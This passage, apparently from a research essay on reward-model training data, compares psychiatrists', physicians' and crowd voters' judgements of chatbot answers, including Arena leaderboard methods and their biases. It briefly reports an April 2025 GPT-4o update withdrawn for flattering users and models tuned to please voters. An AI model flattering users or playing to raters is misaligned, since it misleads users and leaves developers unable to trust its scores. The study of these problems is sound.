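The disagreement looks milder when measured in points on the scale. On average, a psychiatrist's score was about half a point from the mean of the three. Most answers got high marks for safety, so part of the low ICC on the two harm factors may come from a shortage of harmful answers to tell apart. Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met. Borgohain and Mariathas cite trials in which clinicians diagnosing the same people reached a kappa of only 0.28 for major depression.

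Experts disagreed more where mistakes could be fatal. Their scores for answers to suicidal users were on average 0.598 points from the mean, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm. Jafari and colleagues say these categories had the most disagreement, although in their own results answers about hallucinations were slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is 0.137 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.024 to 0.256. The two rank near opposite ends of the ten categories, so if the researchers picked the pair after seeing the results, the evidence is weaker than the interval suggests.

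The psychiatrists also differed in a steady direction. A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different idea of what a good answer does:

- Psychiatrist A put safety first and asked of every answer whether it could hurt someone. An answer that avoided harm generally passed, even if it did little to help.
- Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. To B, a safe answer so cold that the user closes the chat has failed.
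- Psychiatrist C looked for cultural context, on the grounds that the same words can suit one community and be wrong for another. C also expected the chatbot to be explicit about its limits.

The factor on boundaries shows how such a difference affects scores. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), explaining that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues note that C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A gave a 4, but this is close to C's overall rate of 92%, so C would usually have given a 2 whatever A thought. They also take the negative alpha to mean that one psychiatrist scored high where others scored low. The three averages suggest a simpler explanation, that the psychiatrists differed in strictness as the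 two doctors did earlier, and the small positive ICC fits it.

The wording of the scale may have caused part of the gap. A 2 was for answers that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 was for answers that stated the chatbot's role clearly and recommended professional care where needed. An answer that refers the user to a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Psychiatrist A seems to have based the score on the referral, and Psychiatrist C on the missing reminder. If the rubric had made the referral and the reminder separate yes-or-no items, both psychiatrists might well have marked them the same way. They would still have disagreed about how much the reminder matters, but a developer could have seen that disagreement and dealt with it when setting the weights.

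Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help. They argue that the psychiatrists understood the task, that settling the differences would require someone to give up a defensible clinical philosophy, and that long discussions can produce conformity instead of independent judgement. The interviews support the first two points, but the researchers didn't try a longer session or a revised scale. The psychiatrists also explained their scores only after giving them, so some of the explanations may be rationalisations.

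The scores fit the three outlooks less neatly than Jafari and colleagues suggest. They report that C found the answers less adequate and more harmful than A and B did, but they read a high harm score as more harm. In the rubric shown to the psychiatrists, a 5 means no harm. By that rubric, C saw the least harm, B saw the most, and A, who put safety first, was in the middle.

Average disagreement varied little between chatbots, from 0.502 points for Llama 3.2 to 0.546 for Grok-4. It varied much more on individual factors. GPT-5's answers divided the psychiatrists most on boundaries (0.921), Grok-4's on empathy (0.684), and Claude 4 Sonnet's on the severity of harm (0.546). So a developer who measures agreement on one model's answers can't assume the same level for another model, including a new version of its own chatbot.

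### 186 physicians and yes-or-no criteria

Borgohain and Mariathas found what at first looks like the opposite in the HealthBench data. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but which physician did the marking mattered very little. Physicians' general strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in marks, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. Neither explained the other 81.8%. Removing the marks of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disputes by 0.06 percentage points.

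Borgohain and Mariathas also call the 2.4% an ICC, but it measures something different from the ICC in the psychiatrists' study. The psychiatrists' ICC is the share of variation due to the answers, so a low value indicates poor agreement. The 2.4% is the share due to the physicians, so a low value means only that few of them were consistently harsher or more lenient than the rest.

Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement was roughly 0.36, which is low on any of the usual scales. They differed on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who did that at random would differ on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35.4%, of cases. The corrected agreement is therefore 1 − 22.5/35.4.

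The unexplained 81.8% mixes disagreements between physicians with real differences in answer quality that both physicians noticed, because the analysis has no separate term for the individual answer. If both physicians agree that an answer fails a criterion most answers meet, that also counts as unexplained variation.

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for anything that would predict when physicians disagreed. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often this happened. A program that used numerical summaries of each case's full text predicted disagreement no better than chance. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

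Missing information made more difference. OpenAI's physicians had separately labelled 711 of the prompts according to the kind of uncertainty they contained, and the rates of dispute were:

| Kind of uncertainty in the prompt | Cases in dispute |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of a dispute by 2.55, while real medical ambiguity left them almost unchanged (multiplied by 1.01). The daughter's question about her mother's blood thinner could contain both problems. She doesn't say whether her mother hit her head when she fell, so one physician may imagine a bruised knee and another a possible brain bleed. Even if she had given every detail, it would still be unclear how much extra bleeding is worth a lower risk of stroke.

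This is encouraging, because a developer can add missing details to a prompt but can't make medicine more certain. Still, the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disputes. The finding on ambiguity may also depend on what the criteria cover. If a criterion is whether an answer says the evidence is mixed, two physicians can agree that it does while disagreeing about the treatment. And prompts with missing context probably came with harder criteria, such as whether the chatbot asked for the right details. Disputes were most common on criteria about seeking context (30.0%) and least common on those about hedging (19.2%).

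### Why the two studies differ

The format explains much of the contrast. A five-point scale for "boundaries" leaves each psychiatrist to decide what deserves a 4. In HealthBench, physicians chose what to reward when they wrote the criteria, and graders judge only whether an answer meets them. A grader can mark a criterion as met while thinking it shouldn't count, so low variation between graders doesn't show that 186 physicians share the same values.

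The number of raters also matters. One strict member has a large effect on the statistics in a panel of three chosen for their differences, whereas a few strict people among 186 have very little.

The 2.4% also reflects only how strict each physician is overall. A physician can look average overall while being strict about some criteria and lenient about others, as C was strict about empathy and lenient about harm. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this, about half of the 15.8% previously attributed to the criteria shifted to differences in how individual physicians applied particular criteria. That is about 8% of the variation, roughly three times the share due to overall strictness.

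HealthBench has too few graders per case to determine why physicians disagree. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so nearly every disagreement is a one-to-one tie, which could mean that one physician made a mistake or that the profession is evenly split.

The subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the psychiatrists' low agreement, since experts judging emotional support seem able to agree on some qualities. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support answers and agreed well on how far an answer soothed the user (kappa 0.80) or reframed the problem (0.69), but much less on "endorse" (0.40). These estimates are rough because the sample was small.

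Neither design can separate a stable personal reaction to a case from a passing lapse, because nobody rated the same answer twice. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call these pattern noise and occasion noise in *Noise*. A psychiatrist who scores an answer 2 today might score it 4 next week, or might score it 2 every time for a good reason. Occasion noise could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examining borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

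Having experts rate some items twice would help to distinguish disagreement between experts from inconsistency in each expert's own ratings, and it adds little work. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), each annotator answered five questions twice. The study also shows that careful raters can differ widely when a rubric leaves room for interpretation. When judging whether outputs stayed within their scope, one of the five annotators marked only 1 of 30 as below target, while another marked 13.

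The two studies also don't separate the effects of a rater's clinical outlook from those of the rater's own habits. Jafari and colleagues had one psychiatrist per outlook, so C's scores might reflect a concern for culture or C's own habits. The HealthBench physicians are anonymous, and the data don't include their outlooks. A test would need several psychiatrists with each outlook, each rating some answers twice.

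### How many experts to average

If experts disagree, a developer can pay more of them and average their scores. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the result. Start with a single rater whose ICC is r, so that differences between answers make up r of the variation and everything else makes up 1 − r. Averaging k raters leaves the differences between answers as they were but divides the rest by k. The reliability of the average is then:

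r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With the psychiatrists' pooled ICC of 0.269, three raters give a reliability of 0.807/1.538, or 0.525, which matches the figure Jafari and colleagues report. Eight raters give just under 0.75, so reaching 0.75 takes nine. For boundaries, where the ICC is 0.087, it takes 32. Both numbers are uncertain. Within the reported confidence interval for boundaries, the number needed could be anywhere from 22 to 56 psychiatrists, and even that range is estimated from the ratings of only three people.

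Three people may be enough when single ratings are more reliable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), individual human ratings had ICCs of 0.49 to 0.55, and the formula gives 0.74 to 0.78 for an average of three. However, the researchers used a consistency ICC even though different people rated different texts, and Geijer and colleagues recommend another version for that design. A consistency ICC ignores differences in strictness, but a strict trio and a lenient trio would give equally good texts different scores. The published reliability may therefore be too high.

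Low agreement on single items matters less when the goal is to rank whole systems. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer scientists compare research ideas written by AI systems. Two researchers gave the same verdict on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. Yet a ranking of the systems based on a random half of the researchers correlated 0.98 with the full ranking. The researchers made more than 6,000 comparisons among 24 systems, so each system's rank is based on roughly 500 of them.

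A reward model has to score individual answers, and no developer has 500 expert votes on each one. But the model learns from many similar answers, so random mistakes in single labels partly cancel out during training. With a fixed budget, one expert label on each of nine answers may therefore improve the model more than nine labels on one answer. Repeated ratings matter more for the held-out items used to test the model, because a wrong label there makes a correct score count as an error.

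Systematic disagreement does not shrink when the same panel rates more answers. If A, B and C rate another 10,000, C will apply the same standard for disclaimers in every batch, and the reward model will learn whatever mixture of the three standards the panel contains. Hiring more psychiatrists makes the panel's average more stable, because that average moves towards the average view of the profession. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the newcomers are independent and come from the same population as the first three. It gives no reason to think that the profession's average is a sensible standard.

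### An average that nobody holds

Suppose half of all psychiatrists share C's view of boundaries and give a typical answer a 2, while the other half share A's and give it a 4. If a developer asks a thousand of them, the average will be 3, and recruiting another thousand will barely change it. In the rubric, a 3 describes an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. None of the psychiatrists thinks that about this answer, because those who share C's view see no disclaimer and those who share A's see nothing wrong.

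Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging means choosing a new set of values without saying so. That goes too far for some uses of the scores. If C marks every answer two points lower than A does, they still prefer the same answers, and averaging their scores preserves that order. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two answers, so a difference in strictness doesn't affect a developer who collects preference pairs. C's scores don't show how much of the difference came from strictness. Someone who gives nearly everything a 2 may have no preference among those answers, or may have one that the scale was too coarse to record.

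The objection is stronger when the experts want different things. In an invented example, psychiatrists B and C score three answers to a user in distress. The first is warm and has no disclaimer, and B scores it 5 and C scores it 1. The second opens with a blunt reminder that the chatbot is only an AI, and their scores are reversed. The third is lukewarm, with a vague disclaimer halfway through, and both score it 3.5. The third answer has the highest average, 3.5 against 3 for the others, although neither psychiatrist would choose it. A reward model trained on these averages would push a chatbot towards writing more answers like the third.

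A compromise can be reasonable, and committees often choose an option that is nobody's favourite because everyone can accept it. B and C might both accept the lukewarm answer, but an average can't show whether they would. Two scores of 3 have the same mean as a 1 and a 5, but two 3s mean that both psychiatrists find the answer passable, while a 1 means that one of them thinks it is terrible.

The outlook that prevails also affects who gains and who loses. Strict disclaimers may keep some people from relying too much on a chatbot, but they may drive away others who can't afford a therapist and have nowhere else to turn. Averaging A's scores with C's sets a level of risk for both groups, even if nobody at the company discussed it.

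Jafari and colleagues suggest checking agreement separately for each factor and averaging scores only where it is adequate. None of their eight factors meets their own thresholds, though active listening came closest. Where agreement is too low, they recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start and keeping it attached to each score. Answers that sharply divide the experts would go to a person for review or make the chatbot more cautious. A crisis line could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. Developers of a general-purpose chatbot can't choose whom to favor in advance, because the next user may be idly curious about coping techniques or in danger, and the first message doesn't always make clear which.

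## Building a reward signal from large numbers of votes

A developer who relies on votes gives up most of the controls that an expert panel allows. Nobody checks the voters' qualifications, trains them to use a rating scale or asks for their reasons, and each voter judges answers to a different question. In return, the developer gets far more judgements, and they come from the people who asked the questions.

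The best-documented pool of votes comes from Arena, the public comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on its text leaderboard on 22 November. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, gives totals of more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations for the whole platform, which also compares images, video and code. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, although many of the conversations are with a single model.

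### From a click to a score

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic procedure. A visitor types any prompt, and two models answer it side by side, with their names hidden until after the vote. The visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie, marks both as bad, or keeps chatting until one model does better. The team chose comparisons because it saw no way to get so many strangers to apply the same grading scale.

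Arena then filters the votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena limits how often the most common prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes. Otherwise, a greeting typed by thousands of people could strongly affect the ranking. Arena also uses a language model to find prompts such as "What is your name?", because a visitor who knows which model is answering may vote for the brand. Arena discards those conversations, which make up less than 4% of votes.

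The last step is to fit a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates one strength for each AI model. Some pairs are compared more often than others, so Arena gives less weight to each vote on a common pair. It reports the strengths on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In November 2026, the top model led the second by 7 points, so it should win about 51% of their comparisons.

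A reward model scores individual answers rather than whole models, but it can be trained on the same vote records. The developer keeps each prompt, its two answers and the vote, and trains on them like any other preference pair. Each pair usually has only one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt.

### Correcting for style

Voters tend to reward answers that are long and heavily formatted. To separate this from the quality of the content, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula:

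P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + g·z)))

Here sA and sB are the strengths of the two models, z is A's answer length minus B's, divided by their total length, and g is the effect of length on votes, which the fit estimates from all the comparisons. A 20-token difference gives a z of 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens (word fragments) long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

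Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, and its answers are always twice as long. The difference in length divided by the combined length is then 0.33. If g, the weight on length, were 0.9, length would account for 0.9 × 0.33, or 0.30, of the gap. The remaining 0.11 means that A would win about 53% of the time if the answers were equally long.

In the real data, length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emojis and emotional tone. A developer can do the same with a reward model by including the length term in training and dropping it when scoring answers, so that padding doesn't raise an answer's score.

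Li and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is only observational. An answer may be longer because it works through the problem properly, and correcting for length then removes credit it deserved. The method also involves a value judgement, since somebody has to decide that length and lists are distractions. A worried reader may prefer a bulleted list because it helps.

Other corrections are easier to defend. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, although position has no bearing on quality, and also favoured models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to correct for each bias.

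### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down rate a single answer without comparing it to another. A developer can train a reward model to predict the probability that a click is positive. When users compare two answers, a hard question or a bad mood affects both ratings and mostly cancels out. A reward model trained on thumbs ratings may instead learn that answers to tax questions get low scores regardless of their content.

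Self-selection is a bigger problem, because only some users click. If 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 2% of them click thumbs-up while 10% of the others click thumbs-down, the developer receives 16 positive clicks and 20 negative ones. Only 44% of the clicks are positive, although 80% of the users were satisfied. If a new version flatters people and satisfied users become twice as likely to click, the positive share rises to 62%, even though no more users are satisfied. OpenAI added thumbs data to the training of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, then withdrew the update because the model flattered users too much.

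Developers can also infer satisfaction from what users do. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked AI agents partly by whether people download the files they produce, ask them to try again or express disapproval. These measures have selection problems too. One originally counted only whether a model fixed its mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. In September, Arena changed the measure to cover every turn it could judge.

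### What the Expert category selects

Arena has had an Expert leaderboard since November 2025. Its method is narrower than Arena's own descriptions, which can give the impression that experts do the judging. The help page attributes the prompts to "expert contributors" (Arena, 2026), and LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* refers to "expert users".

According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model is given each prompt without the answers and tags those that show the kind of reasoning or knowledge typical of an expert. It tags about 5.5% of prompts. Arena then ranks models using only the votes on those prompts. The procedure doesn't check who wrote the prompts or who voted, so the votes may not come from experts.

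The person who writes a prompt on Arena's text leaderboard also votes on the answers, so the voter is an expert if the tag is right about the writer. But the tag can be wrong. One of the published examples asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it proves that Nash equilibria exist. A professor of economics might write that, but so might a student studying for an exam, who would struggle to spot a flaw in the proof. People can also paste in questions from a textbook. A surgeon who asks a plain question about a dose, on the other hand, probably gets no tag.

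Votes on Expert prompts separate the models more clearly. LMArena compared equal numbers of votes and found that the top 30 models spanned 84 points on Expert prompts, compared with 56 on prompts in general. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 trailed Grok 4.1 by 5 points on general prompts but led by 105 on Expert ones, enough to win about 65% of comparisons. The wider spread makes it unlikely that the voters were mostly guessing, since random votes pull scores together, but it doesn't show that they were right. Harder questions may expose larger differences between models, but a shared taste for confident answers could also spread the scores.

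LMArena also cites GDPval, an OpenAI test that relies on experts in many occupations. The LMArena and GDPval rankings share five models and put them in the same order, except that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are swapped. This agreement is encouraging, but five models is a very small sample, and LMArena expects its tags to be looser and noisier than the work of hired experts.

Arena's occupational leaderboards work similarly. A language model sorts prompts into 23 fields, and Arena (2026) counts 3,086,586 votes under software, about a third of all text votes. The daughter's question about her mother's blood thinner would go under medicine, where her vote would count as much as a cardiologist's.

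### What the total leaves out

Suppose 100 people vote on two answers to the same question. Sixty choose A because it is slightly quicker to read. The other 40 choose B because A leaves out a warning they needed. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in A's favour. The gap would be the same if the 60 had needed A badly and the 40 had hardly cared.

Strong preferences can affect the vote total when they make people choose more consistently. If 60 voters mildly prefer answer A and each choose it 55% of the time, while 40 strongly prefer B and each choose it 99% of the time, A gets about 33 of the 100 votes and loses. But nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time, so a voter whom answer A would annoy can count the same as one whom it would endanger.

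*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) proves that when voters differ in ways the data don't record, standard training produces a reward model that ranks answers by Borda count. In an election under this rule, a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower, and the candidate with the most points wins.

If every pair of answers is compared equally often, the best fit of the Bradley–Terry model makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so the answer with more total wins must have the higher score, regardless of which answers it beat.

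For example, let 60 voters rank three answers A, B, C and let 40 rank them B, C, A, with everyone voting on every pair:

| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60 to 40 |
| A against C | 60 to 40 |
| B against C | 100 to 0 |

A has 120 wins, B has 140 and C has 40. The fit puts B about 0.31 above A. It therefore predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, but A actually beats B 60 to 40.

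This may be a good result, because everyone ranks B first or second, while 40 people rank A last. But B leads only because the pool includes C, which nobody prefers to B. Without C, A would lead again, by 0.41. The developer chooses which answers people compare, and may not realise that this choice can change whose preferences prevail.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of plausible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range may mean that voters are applying different standards, and a cautious developer can then use the low end. They tried this on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, and it made the resulting model less vulnerable to prompts designed to get around its safety training. Someone still has to decide how cautious to be when the range is wide.

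### Careless voters and missing preferences

Random clicking does limited damage. If 73% of attentive voters prefer A to B and a fifth of all voters choose at random, A still gets 68% of the votes. The gap in log-odds shrinks from 1 to 0.77, but A still ranks above B. A bot that always votes for one company's model is more dangerous, because its votes all push the result in the same direction.

Chiang and colleagues proposed a test for unusual voters. It compares each new vote with earlier votes on the same two models, calculates how surprising the vote is, and combines the results for each IP address. A long run of odd votes is much more suspicious than a single one. In September 2025, Arena added a filter for anomalous voters to its pipeline to remove people who vote arbitrarily.

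Companies that collect votes inside their own chatbots have a similar problem. They can't plant test questions with known answers, because the users write the prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing answers from two models of different strength. An attentive user should choose the stronger model more often, while a careless one should choose each about half the time:

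P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random voting to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.7, a user with η = 0.5 picks the stronger model 60% of the time. The program starts with an initial estimate of how attentiveness varies among users, uses it and each user's votes to estimate their η, then updates the initial estimate and repeats until the estimates stabilize. It then keeps only the votes of attentive users. Cai and Li report that this filtering improves the models trained on the votes.

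The votes alone can't determine both η and μ. A rate of 60% fits both a perfectly attentive user (η = 1) with μ = 0.6 and a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate it from a few tens of examples. A small set of expert judgements then determines which members of the public count as attentive.

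The method also needs many votes per person. With μ at 0.6, it takes about 100 votes to tell an attentive user from someone voting at random with reasonable confidence. Chiang and colleagues' early data averaged 2.7 votes per user. Regular chatbot users may eventually cast 100 votes, but most passing visitors won't.

More worryingly, the formula treats unusual taste as carelessness. Someone who reads every word but prefers the weaker model's short answers will get a low η. If the 40 voters who were badly served by answer A have similar needs on other questions, the filter could remove them and make the majority look larger. Chiang and colleagues' test carries the same risk because it also flags people who vote differently from earlier voters.

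Even an attentive person may have no settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) draws on a 1964 survey study by Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political questions more than once often gave unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because they were asked. Other people form a preference on the spot, and the wording or the order of the options can change it. Still others have a firm view but interpret the question differently. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting.

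Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking annotators' consistency before deciding how to combine their judgements, by showing them some items twice, in different words or in a different order. The researchers found that in two existing sets of human feedback, inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a scale of 100. The check would not catch an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "comforting", because that person is consistent.

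Those figures show that the choice of filter matters a great deal, but not that the filtered verdicts are closer to what people value, since inconsistent annotators may also differ from the rest in background or outlook. The ratings also came from research participants, not from users seeking help from a chatbot. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula usually knows which answer helped, so the worry applies more to votes about whether a chatbot should take a political side or tell a daughter to overrule her mother. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality reflect real preferences.

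### Who votes, and who plays to the voters

A pool of votes reflects the preferences of the people who choose to vote. In Chiang and colleagues' early data, 77% of the conversations were in English. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), an article about a competing service from Scale AI, describes the voters on other platforms as mostly tech enthusiasts. Scale AI's service has volunteers in more than 100 countries, but they are also self-selected, since they get free access to expensive models. Collecting more votes gives a more precise estimate of the voters' preferences but doesn't make the voters more representative.

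Companies can also learn what the voters like. In April 2025, Meta announced a high Arena score for its Llama 4 Maverick model, but the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the released model "actually has no tuning for that at all" and therefore ranked lower. Arena responded that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It published a sample of the votes and ranked the public version separately.

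Real people had preferred the experimental model's answers. A reward model that predicts Arena votes well would therefore push a chatbot towards the same crowd-pleasing habits, and developers could not tell from the scores alone whether its answers had become more useful.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raised broader complaints, including that some companies had tested several private versions of a model and published only the best result. The paper counted 27 from Meta alone before Llama 4. Choosing the best of many results inflates the score even when all the versions are equally good. With 27 equal versions and a margin of error of 10 points either way, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average, which is more than the 7 points between first and second place in November 2026.

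The paper also argued that makers of closed models received more Arena data than makers of open ones, which helped them tune their models to the preferences of Arena's voters. It also objected that Arena had retired many models without telling their developers. Retiring a model changes which opponents the remaining models face, and in the three-answer example, removing C alone reversed the order of A and B.

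Arena disputed parts of the analysis and defended private testing. It argued that every company was free to submit models for testing, so a company that submitted more had no unfair advantage. This addresses the complaint about equal treatment, but a company still gets a statistical bonus from picking the best of many results. Arena also has a commercial interest in private testing. Its paid evaluation service had brought it to $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026).

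In September 2025, Arena began marking a model's score as preliminary if the model had been tested anonymously before its release. The label stays until the public version has collected enough new votes. New votes dilute a lucky result, because the luck is unlikely to repeat. They do much less to correct the score of a model that a company has tuned to the tastes of Arena's visitors, because the same kind of visitor casts the new votes.

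## Comparing expert and crowd judgements of the same answers

Both findings could be right. Experts differ in how much detail they like, just as users do, so taste lowers both agreement figures. Errors that users miss mostly lower the agreement between users and experts, because experts who check the facts will tend to find the same errors. MultiPref could help test this explanation, but Zhang and colleagues analysed all four annotators together and didn't look for different causes among experts and crowdworkers.

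Reward models trained on the majority's choices gave their preferred answer a 79% chance of winning on average when the annotators agreed. They were about as confident when the annotators disagreed, and still gave their preferred answer a 66% chance when most annotators had called a tie. If two experts prefer a short answer and a crowdworker prefers a long one, a model trained only on the majority label gets no information about the disagreement.

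### Professional and lay judgements of writing

The evidence of a split is less direct for writing. The reward model that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained on professional edits agreed with professional writers 66% of the time, but it predicted Arena users' choices no better than chance. This suggests that editors and voters look for different things. However, no professional judged the pairs that Arena users voted on, so the poor predictions may be due to a flaw in the reward model rather than a difference in taste. The voters may also have chosen the more useful answer, whatever they thought of its prose.

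If visitors to a voting site usually choose the answers that experts would choose, a developer loses little by relying on their votes. Several studies have tested whether they do by having both groups judge the same material. Interpreting the results requires knowing how often experts agree with one another. If a user agrees with an expert 75% of the time and two experts agree 77% of the time, replacing the user with a second expert would hardly change the labels. But if two experts agree 90% of the time, the user's 75% is well below what a second expert would achieve.

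A fair comparison also pairs one individual's ratings with another's. An average of several people's ratings varies less than a single person's, so a crowd average can agree with an expert average more closely than two individual experts agree with each other, even if the crowd knows much less.

### General chat

The best-known study comes from the early days of Chatbot Arena. Chiang and colleagues took a random sample of 160 comparisons in which users had chosen between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, and had experts judge them again. The experts, graduate students at Berkeley, didn't know which model had written which answer and had to check the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) did much the same for models that accept images, with three PhD students judging 100 comparisons.

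| Comparisons | User with expert | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |
| Image models, without ties | 72% | 77% |
| Image models, with ties | 56% | 59% |

Chiang and colleagues put the gap between user-expert agreement and agreement among experts at 5 to 10 percentage points, but it differed greatly between their two sets of comparisons. Against Llama-2-13B, users agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time on average, 14.5 points less than the experts agreed with each other. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the gap was one point, and users agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did.

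"Chatbot Arena: An Open Platform for Evaluating LLMs by Human Preference" attributes most of the gap between users and experts to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer. Users preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of comparisons, while the two experts preferred it in 89.4% and 86.9%. These win rates are consistent with the paper's explanation of the gap, but careless voting would have a similar effect. If the experts were right and just under a fifth of users voted at random, the win rate would fall from the experts' average of 88% to 81%, even if no user was misled by a false claim.

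The experts also had instructions, which the users did not. A Berkeley graduate student may know no more about blood thinners than the person who asked, but has a good chance of finding an error after searching online for four minutes. The study therefore compares careful checking with casual voting at least as much as it compares experts with the public. The users also had an advantage, because they had written the prompts and knew what they wanted.

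The gap for image models was five points without ties and three with them. In a sample of 100 comparisons, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Chou and colleagues also ranked the models using a larger set of 516 expert judgements, and the resulting order was close to the one from users' votes (a rank correlation of 0.87). Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models probably make fewer obvious errors, so voters may now find the remaining errors harder to notice.

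### Two experts and two crowdworkers on every pair

MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 preference pairs, allows a more even comparison because two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on the same five-point scale.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared experts with crowdworkers and found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of answer pairs. With only two people in each group, a disagreement leaves no majority, so the result depends on the rule for resolving disagreements. The share of pairs on which experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% across the rules Jha tried. The main analysis avoids this problem by using only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs, sometimes because one group called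 a tie, and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

Jha treats the 9.2% as a minimum, because pairs of answers on which each group agrees internally are probably easier to judge. Two pairs of experts would also sometimes contradict each other, but MultiPref has only one pair of experts per item, so that rate can't be measured for comparison.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how often this could happen. Suppose that 80% of people prefer answer A, whether or not they are experts. Two people chosen at random will both pick A 64% of the time and both pick B 4% of the time. Take two such pairs of people and keep only the cases in which each pair is unanimous. The chance that they contradict each other is:

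(2 × 0.64 × 0.04) / (0.64 + 0.04)² = 11%

So a rate of 9.2% is possible even if experts and crowdworkers have exactly the same preferences.

The same paper's second dataset compares the judgements of two groups, recruited experts and MT-Bench's authors. MT-Bench is a test of chatbots. On the 246 items where the judges within each group were unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time. They contradicted each other about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did, although the questions and models were different.

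There is some evidence that MultiPref's expert and crowd groups differ. Jha had three language models judge a sample of the pairs, with the answers in both orders. When a model gave the same verdict in both orders, it agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. If the groups were interchangeable, a model should match both equally often. Over all sampled pairs, the difference was smaller, at 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the three models it could have been zero.

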